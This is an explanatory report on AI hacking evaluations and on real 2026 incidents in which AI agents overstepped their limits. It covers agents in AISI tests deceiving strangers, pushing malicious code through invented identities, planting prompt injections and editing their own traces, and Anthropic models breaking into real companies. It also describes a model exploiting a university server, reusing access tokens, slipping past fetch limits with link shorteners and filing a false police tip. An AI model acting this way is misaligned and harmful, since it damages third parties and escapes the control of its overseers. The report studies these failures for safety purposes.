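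In May, AISI tested a later saved version of Mythos Preview. It completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* With so few attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%, assuming each attempt had the same chance of success. But even one complete run shows that the model could do every step in the chain, which no model had managed a few weeks earlier.

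Both ranges were easy targets in important respects. AISI describes them as small, undefended networks where the attacker is already inside. Nobody was there to notice the intrusion and respond, and a model was not penalized for setting off alarms. Operators in a real control room could have disconnected the network or switched to manual control. The model also had a budget of up to 100 million tokens for each attempt, and AISI expected a larger budget to improve the results further.

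The earlier failures are still useful evidence because they show where models got stuck. In Cooling Tower, a model had to get through the office network before it could reach the controllers, so the test could not measure how well models handled industrial equipment until one was good enough at ordinary hacking. Many real plants are set up the same way, so as models get better at breaking into office networks, they also get closer to reaching the machines.

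### Progress on office networks

That progress has been fast. AISI estimates how long each of a set of shorter hacking tasks would take a human expert, then calculates the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. In November 2025, it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. In February 2026 it revised the figure to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. Mythos Preview succeeded in every attempt at the six longest tasks, which were estimated to take an expert eight to 12 hours, so the set was no longer hard enough to find its limit.

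AISI has since built harder ranges, and its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports on the hardest so far. Zero Energy simulates the office network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. Despite its name, it contains no power plant. Its designers gave it much better security than The Last Ones and did not plant a route for the models to find.

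| Range | Model | Complete runs |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones (office network) | Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| | Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 |
| | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower (industrial control system) | Mythos Preview, April 2026 | None |
| | GPT-5.5 | None |
| | Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy (better-protected office network) | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
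| | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

An unrelated technical fault ended a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. The median successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168 (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*), compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Both models built their own tools and tested their own hypotheses about the network, something AISI had not seen in its ranges before.

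If the IT steps stopped earlier models in Cooling Tower, these two would probably do better than 3 in 10 there. This is a guess, because a model can be excellent at office networks and still misread a control system.

Zero Energy also had weaknesses as a test. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that a set-up mistake gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI had intended. They had no passwords, but they began roughly where an intruder would be after the first break-in. The network had automated security controls but no team watching it. The models also had no internet access. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how AISI restricted that access in its tests after agents took action against real people during an earlier evaluation. The result therefore doesn't show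 whether a model could get in from the web.

A defender could greatly limit how far an attacker gets. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), a team of agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 attacked a simulated company network with about 20 computers. In the better of two sessions, it took full control of 11 of the 13 computers it had discovered, in just over four hours. In other tests, AI agents defended a network and sometimes kept the attacker from all of its targets. Most small utilities have no such defender, but the experiment shows that results from an undefended test network can't be assumed to hold for a defended one.

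### Whether refusals would stop an attacker

AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards for Zero Energy. With those safeguards on, the public version of GPT-6.2 Astra should refuse or limit much of this work. According to Thesis9, OpenAI offers a more permissive version only to approved security users and continues to monitor them.

Such safeguards make an attack harder, but attackers can bypass them. The Decoder reported that AISI staff testing GPT-5.5 took six hours to develop a jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request they tried, including tasks for agents. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times. In Monterrey, the attacker used commercial models, and any refusals they gave did not prevent the intrusion.

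An attacker can also choose a model with weaker safeguards. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026 (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The agency attributes the low cost of these attacks largely to free hacking software, which attackers combine with cheap open models or with access bought from illegal resellers. It added that none of the weaknesses they exploited were new. The methods used in Monterrey were also familiar, and the AI mainly saved the attacker time and effort.

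A utility that gives an AI agent access to its email and internal files may also give attackers a way into its office network. Attackers usually have to find that first way in themselves, although in AISI's ranges they start with it. If the agent obeys an instruction planted in a message, the attacker has a program working for them inside the network. None of the attacks and tests above began this way, but the prompt injections that worked on browsers and home assistants could be tried on an office agent with little change.

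### A real failure and a simulated success

Monterrey and Cooling Tower are evidence about different questions, although their results seem to conflict. Before Zero Energy, AISI deliberately left a weak route in its ranges for models to find. The success in Cooling Tower therefore shows that a model with a foothold in a network can complete an industrial attack when a route exists and nobody interferes, but not how many real plants have such a route.

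The Monterrey attack involved a real utility's network rather than one designed for a test. The model found one promising entrance but could not log in. This is evidence that a basic barrier can hold, but it is a single case, and the barrier was a password. If the utility had kept the factory password, the same attempts might have succeeded. The attack also took place about three months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so it is a poor guide to whether a newer model would give up after the login attempts failed or look for another way in.

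Publicly known cases are also a selective sample. This one became public because investigators recovered the attacker's files. Failed attempts that left no such trace would go unnoticed, and a utility might not know or announce that an intruder had used AI. An attack that stopped the water would be much harder to hide, so the lack of any known case is better evidence against physical damage than against quiet intrusions.

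Together, the two results make it likely that the best models, without their safeguards, could reach the control systems of some poorly protected plants. They are much weaker evidence about what would happen next. Even at Monterrey, a correct password would only have opened a page of controls. To cause harm, someone would still have had to work out which settings mattered and change them, and the utility's safeguards and staff would have had to fail to correct the change.

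Forecasts about AI differ most from the evidence so far on this last step. CSET's *Destructive Cyber Operations and Machine Learning*, a pre-ChatGPT report from a Georgetown University research centre, predicted that using machine learning to model an industrial process would make advanced attackers fail less often, but found no benefit for unsophisticated ones. It also described two subtler uses, both of which require data from inside the plant: feeding the plant false sensor readings so that it adjusts itself in a damaging way, and falsifying data to hide an attack in progress.

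The Monterrey case partly contradicts CSET's forecast about unsophisticated attackers, because Claude gave someone with no apparent knowledge of OT a target and a plan for reaching it. But CSET was writing about the physical process, and nothing in the case shows that Claude could have told the attacker how to damage a pump. A language model could plausibly help with that too, since manuals for common equipment are on the web and Coscientist learned to operate an unfamiliar laboratory device from a manual. The layout of a particular plant and the limits its engineers have set are usually not public, but an intruder could steal those documents from the office network. A model could then help sort through them, as the GPT models did with large amounts of stolen files in Monterrey.

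Defenders are testing related tools on more realistic equipment. ALOHA, an AI tool from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government lab, reconstructs known attacks so that defenders can practise against them. In simulated attacks on a water treatment plant, it completed sequences of more than 100 steps in three hours, according to AFCEA. It can also prepare the methods in a criminal group's leaked handbook in about an hour, a job that used to take 20 to 30 days. These results are good evidence that AI can speed up an attack someone has already worked out, but weaker evidence that it could work out a new one for a plant it has never seen.

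In November 2026, *Cyber chief*, from the British government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warned that the UK would face AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years, and blamed years of cheap technology for leaving organisations exposed. The forecast covers attacks whether or not they succeed, so the Monterrey case would already fit it if it had happened in the UK.

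## What happened when tests combined the open web with relaxed restrictions?

In July 2026, staff at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) discovered that AI agents in one of their hacking tests had tried to deceive real people on the internet. The agents had live web access and their developers' filters were off, so these runs are the closest thing so far to a direct trial of less restricted models on the open web. At about the same time, Anthropic disclosed that models in its own tests, which had web access by mistake, had broken into real companies' systems. Neither organisation reported physical harm. In all these runs the testers had also told the model to hack a target, so it is hard to say how much the web access or the missing filters contributed.

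### AISI's 122 runs

Each agent had to break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. To compare two versions of this challenge, AISI ran seven models on them, 122 times in total, according to its *Incident Report*. AISI allowed internet access so that the agents could download tools, and it switched off the developers' cyber classifiers to measure the models' full capabilities. The models' refusal training remained in place. Risky Bulletin's *Meta's AI joins Anthropic and OpenAI in the hacky-hacky* reports that some of Claude Mythos 5's internal guardrails still kept it from hacking more extensively.

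In 10 of the 122 runs, AISI counted 19 actions that went beyond the limits of the test.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos 5 overstepped in 21% of its 43 runs, but with so few runs, its true rate under these conditions could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 35%. The five other models averaged about nine runs each, and even a model that oversteps one time in ten would have a 39% chance of not overstepping in nine runs.

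These estimates wrongly treat the runs as independent. One agent left public messages on GitHub, a site where developers share code, offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. Later agents found and used the accounts and material it had left behind. According to Chaos Labs' *When Cyber Agents Go Off-Script*, the GPT-5.6 Sol agent took over an account that a Mythos 5 agent had created. Sol might not have overstepped if the Mythos 5 agent had not acted first.

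Most of the 19 actions came from a single Mythos 5 agent that worked for more than 30 hours. It could not find a way into the simulated network, so it searched GitHub and concluded from coincidental names that two unrelated developers were part of the exercise. It then tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to accept the code. It also sent deceptive messages and files to real people and planted prompt injections for other AI systems to find, whereas people had written the planted text in the earlier experiments with hostile web pages.

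A member of the public warned that the code was malicious. The agent denied this, edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered returning under a new name. The maintainer rejected the code. AISI noticed the activity on 28 July, three days after the first unsanctioned actions, when its general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test machine. Staff stopped all the runs within about an hour.

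AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but there were some effects outside the test. Strangers received deceptive messages, and a wary GitHub user ran some of the malicious code in an isolated environment, which the agent could briefly access. In a separate run, code from a Mythos 5 agent ran in at least 53 of the isolated environments that GitHub uses for untrusted software. Chaos Labs reports that the final version of the code aimed at the open-source project would not have worked outside the test network, but that earlier versions could have compromised developers or users. These were therefore mostly attempts at digital harm. AISI acknowledged that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, that avoiding it depended on alert people, and that no technical barrier would reliably have stopped a more capable agent.

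### Why AISI thinks it happened

AISI's basic explanation is that the agent was trying to complete its task. Nobody told it to deceive anyone, but deception was one of the routes it found when the intended ones failed. An error in the prompt made this more likely. In a number of runs, the prompt wrongly marked the intended entry point as off limits, so the agent concluded that no permitted solution existed. AISI doubts that the error fully explains the behaviour, because agents also overstepped in some runs with correct instructions.

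The prompt listed which networks the agent could and could not attack, but it didn't forbid deceiving people or limit how the agent could use the public internet. AISI had not thought such instructions necessary for models with alignment training, which is meant to make a model act as its developers intend. AISI also had no system designed to monitor the test as it ran.

Willison (2026) called the attacks on real targets "entirely unsurprising" given open internet access and with the classifiers off. Nothing in the set-up would have blocked them, but the missing filters don't explain why the model deceived a stranger, or why 34 of the 35 Sol runs under the same conditions stayed within the limits.

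AISI cautioned that it had seen a small number of events under very specific conditions, that its own design choices had partly enabled them, and that it could not say how likely such behaviour was elsewhere. It was also unsure how far the agent understood that it was affecting real people. At one point the agent reasoned that "GitHub is genuinely real", according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, but it still took the developers to be part of the exercise.

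In October, AISI researchers returned to this question by recreating the test as a simulation (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). Mythos 5 again often reasoned that the people it was targeting were simulated, and gave invalid justifications for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if researchers asked it directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models behaved similarly, though the problem was most prominent in Mythos 5.

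This makes it harder to excuse the behaviour as an honest mistake about what was real. It doesn't prove that the model considered the harm when it attacked, because a direct question may prompt a model to consider something it would otherwise have overlooked. But a model that recognises harm only when asked is still unsafe to leave unattended. AISI (2026) now treats alignment failures as a contributing cause of the incident, along with its test's weak security.

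### Four tests that should have been offline

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment. Two days later, Anthropic began a review of its own old records. It checked 141,006 runs and found three incidents, according to its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In August, it found a fourth in a set of records that the first search had missed.

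All four happened in hacking tests built by Irregular, an outside security firm. As in AISI's challenge, the model had to find a hidden piece of data on another machine. According to the prompt, the environment was a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The prompt didn't limit where the model could look. The usual filters were off, but the models still had their safety training.

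| Model | What it did to real systems | What it did when signs appeared that they were real |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Got into an outside organisation's machine, changed its settings and read one person's personal information | Briefly considered that the machines might be unrelated to the test, then continued until it ran out of tokens |
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | Took data from a company with nearly the same name as the fictional target; in the most aggressive run, also deleted a user's account | Recognised in all four runs that the company was real, and did not stop in any of them |
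| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, then got into a security company's database | Wrote that this would be wrong on the real internet, decided that the internet was simulated, and continued |
| Internal research model | Broke into one outside company's system | Tested whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was a replica; stopped much later, when it recognised a real company |

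These cases caused actual harm, all of it digital. Models read, copied and in one case deleted other people's data. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed the intrusions. The malicious software could have done more damage, but it was publicly available for less than an hour, and Anthropic believes that all 15 systems that installed it belonged to security companies that deliberately test new software in isolation. One of them leaked its login details in the process.

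The early Opus 4.6 case looks most like an accident. The model had made its target unreachable by mistake, recognised that it could no longer solve the task, and tried to give up, but the command for giving up didn't work because of a fault in Anthropic's software. The model tried to give up seven more times during the run and otherwise kept looking for the data.

AISI's 10 in 122 is more informative than Anthropic's figures about what models do once they are online, because every AISI run had internet access. Anthropic's first three incidents involved six of 141,006 runs, but that total consists of runs in which a model could have obtained access, and in most of them it may never have done so. Anthropic later searched about 481 million records, including many from outside its hacking tests, and found no further incidents as serious as these. It is therefore less likely to have missed many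 similar cases, though both searches relied largely on AI to read the records.

### Anthropic's July explanation

In July, Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", the harness being the software around the model. Anthropic argued that the models had been wrongly told they were offline, and that a convincing website did not clearly show they had left the exercise, because hacking exercises often contain realistic details. It also argued that the models had pursued only the task they were given.

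Anthropic also took some encouragement from how behaviour differed between the older and newer models. Opus 4.7, the oldest of the three models it then knew were involved, continued after recognising that its target was real. Mythos 5 suspected that its target was real but convinced itself otherwise. The research model, which was the newest, stopped. Anthropic cautioned that three incidents were not a controlled comparison, but said the pattern was consistent with more advanced models responding better.

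AISI's disclosure five days later weakened the first argument, because Mythos 5 also targeted strangers in AISI's testing, and the report mentions no false statement about being offline. Anthropic's own experiments refuted the second argument.

### What changed by September

In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published on 9 September 2026, Anthropic revised its explanation. The company wrote that it had relied too much on the models' stated beliefs. It now saw two failings in the models themselves. One was biased reasoning, or interpreting evidence in whatever way allowed the task to continue. The other was recklessness, or a willingness to keep trying even when this could cause harm.

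Most of the new evidence came from replaying the incidents. The researchers cut the record of a run at a chosen point, changed the text the model saw, and let the same model continue from there many times. If the model's choices depended on whether the target was real, evidence that it was real should have changed them.

| Model | What the researchers changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Added signs that the system was real, just before it committed to publishing the software | It acknowledged that the system might be real in about 88% of replays, up from 11%, but acted outside the test about as often as before (roughly 45%) |
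| Mythos 5 | Stated outright that it had reached the public internet | It never continued by the same route, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated alternative |
| Mythos 5 | Reminded it which systems it was allowed to touch | It stopped 90% of the time if the reminder came immediately before its next action, and 40% if the reminder came three turns earlier |
| Opus 4.7 | Added evidence that the company was real | It still acted against the company in about 67% of replays, compared with 69% before |
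| Opus 4.7 | Added a notice that access was not permitted | It acted in about 23%, almost always only by reading |
| Research model | Nothing; replayed from the point where it had stopped | It stopped again within ten actions in 5.5% of replays |
| Research model | Offered it a way to give up without penalty | It always gave up within four turns of discovering that its target was gone, but only 40% of the time within ten turns of its later debate about whether the internet was real |

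In replays, the research model usually continued when given the same choice again, which undermined the July optimism. Anthropic had presented the model's original decision to stop as the best behaviour in the set. The model might still have stopped later in the replays, but Anthropic couldn't tell how likely that was.

For Opus 4.7, permission mattered more than whether the target was real. It said yes 75% of the time when asked whether it was authorised to access the company's system. When the researchers then asked who had given it permission, it always acknowledged that nobody had. In the replays without added clues, it brought up ownership or authorisation in its reasoning only 1.5% of the time.

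Anthropic was most worried about Mythos 5. Its researchers showed fresh copies of the model one piece of information from the incident at a time, and the copies judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly described the evidence that way in about 1% of its steps. Anthropic attributes this gap to bias.

The comparison probably overstates the bias, because the fresh copies had not seen the prompt, which falsely stated that the environment was a simulation with no internet access. A person told the same thing would also have taken a real website for a good imitation, at least for a while.

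Other results are harder to explain this way. When the researchers asked Mythos 5 about real-world harm, it acknowledged the possibility in 13% of ordinary replies and 27% of private notes that supposedly no operator would read. When it admitted possible harm and they asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or limited its actions in only 7%. A model that simply held a false belief would have no reason to give different answers to different audiences, or to become more certain because someone questioned its plans.

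Anthropic also used tools that try to translate a model's internal activity into words. Their output sometimes indicated that Mythos 5 had doubts it did not express. Anthropic considers these results inconclusive on their own because the tools can produce made-up content.

The replays also have limits. Each began partway through a run, so the model's earlier harmful actions were already in its context and may have made further ones more likely. Other AI models graded most of the responses, and Anthropic trusts the differences between conditions more than any single percentage.

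The September explanation is better supported, but the July explanation was partly right. A clear statement that a system was real or off limits stopped most of the attacks in the replays, so a better prompt would probably have prevented some of the incidents. A working internet block would have prevented all four. The incidents resulted from both the models' bad behavior and the human mistakes that created the situation.

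### How often newer models do the same

Anthropic then built simulated versions of the incidents to test more models from the start of a run. In one scenario, a hacking challenge had no solution within its stated limits, and the model could reach a realistic but fake internet. Anthropic counted the runs, out of 150, in which a model did something severely harmful, such as breaking into an outsider's system or deceiving a person. In another scenario, the model had an ordinary programming or data task that it could not finish without probing or escaping its sandbox, the isolated environment it runs in.

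| Model | Severely harmful action in the hacking challenge | Attempt to leave the sandbox in ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did much better in the hacking challenge than the earlier Mythos 5, as Anthropic emphasises, but Mythos 5 was an unusually bad case. The two newer models did no better than Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, so these results do not show steady progress. The results for ordinary tasks look more like a real improvement.

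These percentages are not estimates of what would happen on the real web. The software that ran the hacking scenario was trying to provoke bad behaviour, which probably raised the rates. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 acted harmfully only in runs where they had correctly concluded that the environment was fake, which makes their behaviour more excusable than that in the real incidents. The simulated rates also correspond only loosely to behaviour on the real web. Opus 4.7 had one of the lowest rates in the simulation, yet it attacked a real company in four separate runs.

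AISI and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). They disagree about why newer models did better, which could be because of improved training or because those models are better at noticing that they are in a test. A simulation can't easily settle this, since a model that behaves well only under observation would get the same score as one that always behaves well. When a model does behave harmfully in a test, Järviniemi and colleagues think evaluators should count it as important evidence of an alignment failure, even if the model reasons that nothing is real.

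### What outside investigators have found

Most of what is known about the four incidents comes from Anthropic, whose models caused them. In September, Anthropic signed an agreement with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, for an investigation of at least eight weeks. METR was to have wide access to records and employees. METR does not appear to have published its findings by early December.

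METR published a related review on 20 October, but with much less access. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based solely on Anthropic's internal report from August. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though the reviewers state that it removed nothing and that they did not change their conclusions. The review is a check on Anthropic's reasoning about risk and can't replace an independent reading of the incident records.

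AISI's investigation of Mythos 5 is the best outside evidence so far, though it covered a different incident. AISI had run the test it was investigating, so, like Anthropic, it had a stake in the findings. The two organisations had different mistakes to explain but reached similar conclusions about the model.

METR has also investigated OpenAI's incident, in which about 700 agents took part in an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. Hugging Face found that the intruders had accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several login credentials, according to OODA Loop's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

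### Whether the causes can be separated

Nobody ran the same model on the same task with and without web access, and with and without its usual restrictions. Every AISI run and all four of Anthropic's incidents combined open internet access, no cyber classifiers and an instruction to break into something. The figure of 10 runs in 122 therefore reflects the combination, and nobody can say how many of those 10 were due to web access or to missing filters.

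Repeating AISI's test with the filters on would only partly solve the problem. Anthropic ran its cyber classifiers on the records of its three best-studied incidents, and they triggered within the first 7,000 tokens, probably because the instructions described a hacking exercise. The filters would have ended the session before the model could overstep. That helps protect against people who want to hack, but it doesn't show what the filters would do if a model overstepped during a harmless task.

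Anthropic tried to get around this by having the classifiers examine only the model's actions. Each classifier flagged more than 40% of the turns in every record, and a single flag is enough to end a session, so filters would probably have interrupted these attacks. The classifier behind Claude Code's auto mode was less consistent: it would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the research model's, perhaps because that run looked like a normal exercise. These results are reconstructions, and a model that meets a real block may change its approach. In a few replays, Mythos 5 often tried to work around the blocks, though only in simple ways.

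The role of web access is clearer. Without it, the models could not have reached or harmed any of these people or companies. But web access did not create the models' tendencies, which also appeared in simulations where they had no real access.

People disagree most about the instruction to attack. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute argued in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* that there is little mystery: "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." In her view, talk of AI "going rogue" hides the decisions of the people who set up the tests. Marius Hobbhahn, head of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, found it more worrying that agents from several developers had repeatedly chosen routes nobody had authorised. He pointed out that the companies have strong financial reasons to prevent this but have not managed to.

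Mitchell's explanation accounts for the hacking better than for the choice of targets. The testers asked for an attack on a simulated network, and a human hacker with that assignment would not normally invent several people to mislead a volunteer programmer. The sandbox results also count against her explanation, because most of the models sometimes pushed past a boundary in tasks unrelated to hacking. But those tasks were simulated, and testing a sandbox's limits is much less serious than breaking into a company. Anthropic considers the worst behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has asked Claude for a cyberattack. Its October report on Claude's actions on live websites is more directly relevant to behaviour in ordinary use.

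The model's training is the possible cause that came closest to a controlled test, because Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5. One practised on tasks meant to teach it to respect limits, such as tasks that rewarded it for accepting that they were impossible. The other was trained without these tasks and was also penalised for asking unnecessary questions. Employees found the second version much more usable, and Anthropic released it. The company now calls leaving out those tasks a mistake.

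In a later experiment, Anthropic took a copy of Mythos 5 from partway through training and trained it further on a larger set of such tasks. The new model averaged about 2.8 for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, compared with 4.1 for the released Mythos 5. This suggests that the first layer of restrictions, inside the model, matters even when filters are off. But the experiment measured reasoning in simulated scenarios, not attacks on real systems.

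Most of the news coverage also paid too little attention to blocked tasks. In AISI's worst run, the agent could not find a way into its target. In Anthropic's incidents, the research model's target had shut down, Opus 4.6 had disabled its own, and Opus 4.7 had searched the permitted system without success. When Anthropic gave the research model a proper way to quit, it always quit soon after losing its target, but did so less often once it had begun debating whether the internet was real. Giving an agent an impossible task and no way to stop may have contributed as much to these incidents as the missing filters did. It is also the condition most likely to occur in ordinary use, since users often ask for things that turn out to be impossible.

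Ciaran Martin, the first head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, objected to treating the summer's incidents as one phenomenon. OpenAI's agents had found a way out of their test, Anthropic's had internet access by accident, and AISI had given its agents access deliberately. He told Scientific American that their shared failure was that nobody was watching the agents. Both organisations have since tightened their monitoring. Even good monitoring can fail if it relies on the model's own account. One of Anthropic's existing monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the software incident, because the model's reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. When the researchers showed the monitor only the actions and their results, it flagged about half.

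## Does a chatbot with its usual restrictions also overstep on live websites?

Claude has sometimes overstepped on live websites when nobody had asked it to hack anything. It ran commands on a university's server during a scientific analysis, avoided a fee during a statistics project, and sent the police a false tip about a murder. No physical harm is known to have followed. It is less clear how many of these cases happened with all the usual restrictions in place.

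### What Anthropic disclosed in October

On 9 October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described four kinds of behaviour that the company had seen in tests and in its own work with Claude:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- getting around a token or fee that restricted access to data
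- using link shorteners to get around limits on the tool that fetches pages

Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic left out most of the organisations' names, at their request and to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

The university case started when Claude Mythos Preview could not reach a tool on the university's website that it needed for its analysis. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic: Claude Sent Philadelphia Police False Murder Tip* (2026), it then took these steps:

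1. It found a script on the university's server that would return any file on request.
2. It used the script to copy the script's own code.
3. It found an injection flaw in that code, meaning that the script could mistake part of a request for a command.
4. It used the flaw to run commands on the server.

The chatbot was given a scientific task, but it did what a hacker might have done. So Melanie Mitchell's explanation of the summer's incidents, that a system told to hack will hack, doesn't cover this case.

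Claude Mythos 5 did something similar with a local government's property map. It found working access tokens (strings of characters that a server accepts as proof of permission) in the map's settings file. It used them to send requests directly to the server behind the map. In another case, while an Anthropic researcher was using it for a statistics project, Mythos 5 obtained a token from a state agency's public dashboard and queried the database without paying the agency's fee.

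The state was almost certainly Georgia. *Anthropic's Claude bypassed a paywall to access Georgia voter data without authorization* (Curi and Isenstadt, 2026), published on 25 October, describes a case that closely matches this one. The "voter data" Claude took was only aggregate vote counts. Anthropic said that Claude had not accessed the voter registration system or any individual voter's records. According to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Bypassed Georgia Paywall, Anthropic Confirms* (2026), an old version of the agency's website issued tokens to visitors, and Claude requested one without being asked to.

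Anthropic described the information as normally available for a fee, but the Georgia secretary of state's office said it was on the state's free Data Hub, as Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's Claude AI Reached Georgia's Election Data* (2026) reported. If the office is right, Claude didn't avoid a fee and the state probably lost nothing. Claude still chose a way into the database that nobody had suggested.

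Anthropic judged that all the cases had minimal real-world impact and were significantly less severe than its earlier cybersecurity incidents. That seems a fair description of the results. To the company's knowledge, none involved customer data. But the method in the university case was closer to the earlier incidents, because the model took control of part of a stranger's computer.

Outsiders have had little chance to check this judgement. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, pointed out that Anthropic makes the models, carried out the investigation and wrote the report. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an AI oversight lab, welcomed the disclosure but said it showed the need for credible outside verification.

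### Which restrictions were in place

Nothing in the published accounts suggests that Anthropic had removed the models' refusal training, but neither Bot Mutiny nor Associated Press' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) specifies which outside filters were running in any of the cases. In the cybersecurity tests described earlier, by contrast, the testers had switched the cyber filters off.

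Anthropic sells Haiku 4.5 as an ordinary product, but offers Mythos 5 to selected customers with some safeguards lifted. Mythos 5's behavior in a statistics project is therefore weaker evidence about the chatbot that most people use.

A cyber filter might have interrupted the university case, because it should detect attempts to exploit a flaw to run commands. It would have been less likely to stop a request for a token that a public website hands out. It would probably not have stopped a false tip to the police, which involves no hacking. This makes the Haiku case the best evidence that a chatbot can overstep with its usual restrictions on, even though the state of the filters is uncertain.

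Claude's use of link shorteners is the clearest case of a model getting around a permission, since the fetch tool must have had limits for Claude to avoid. A link shortener gives a page a second address on a different site, so software that checks only the address may not detect where it leads. The operator of one such service, da.gd, contacted Anthropic, according to Rijo.

### The false tip in Philadelphia

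Anthropic had asked Haiku 4.5 to invent example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. According to Bot Mutiny, the model's instructions banned logins, new accounts, personal data, purchases and destructive submissions, but not submitting forms in general.

One of the pages was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police ask the public for information about real killings. Haiku filled in the tip form for one of the killings. "I may have information regarding this case," it wrote. It claimed to recall someone "matching the description" near the street named on the page. It asked the police to get in touch if this was relevant, but left the fields for a name and contact details empty. Haiku had seen nobody, and the website gave no description of the killer.

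| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 18 July, 11:27 pm | Haiku 4.5 submitted the tip |
| 28 September | Anthropic found it in its records |
| 7 or 8 October | Anthropic told the police |
| 9 October | The police and Anthropic made the case public |

The police and several news organisations date the notification to 7 October. Anthropic added a note to its report giving 8 October, which TechCrunch says was the day the two sides met.

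According to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), the tip entered the website's records, but the notification email went to spam. The police didn't know about the tip until Anthropic told them. They then found it in their records and confirmed that it had been marked as spam and never forwarded for investigation. They saw no sign that anyone had breached their systems.

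The department still called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Anthropic learned of the tip 72 days after it was submitted and told the police nine or ten days later. The company said it had told them as soon as its technical review was complete. The police also objected to an AI system presenting invented information as if it came from someone who knew about a homicide, and asked technology companies to prevent this.

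### How a form can set people in motion

A chatbot can get people to act more cheaply by submitting a web form than by hiring them. A worker on RentAHuman expects payment and can turn down a job, but a police officer or an emergency repair crew may have a duty to respond.

A false tip can lead to physical events. The website's software stores the tip and notifies the police, and someone reads it and decides whether it is credible. If they believe it, officers might visit the street, look for camera footage or question a person who fits the description. The model needs no further access after it presses "submit", because the website and the police carry out the remaining steps.

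In Philadelphia the process stopped at the notification. It left a false entry in a police database but caused no physical harm. Even without the spam filter, investigators might not have pursued the tip far, since it was vague and gave them nobody to call back. But a more detailed false tip could waste their time or cast suspicion on an innocent person. A false report of a current emergency could be worse, because people may have to act before they can check it.

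In 2023, Dan Hendrycks warned that a chatbot might send the police to someone's house. The Philadelphia case partly matches his warning. A commercial model sent the police false information without anyone asking it to, but no officer acted on it.

The spam filter was also an unreliable safeguard. It hid the tip from investigators without alerting them that an AI system was using their form, so they had no warning that further messages might follow.

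### Why the models overstepped

Anthropic calls most of the behaviour "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task as given. This description fits the cases involving the university server, the state database and the link shorteners. Much of the worst behaviour in the cybersecurity tests similarly followed blocked tasks.

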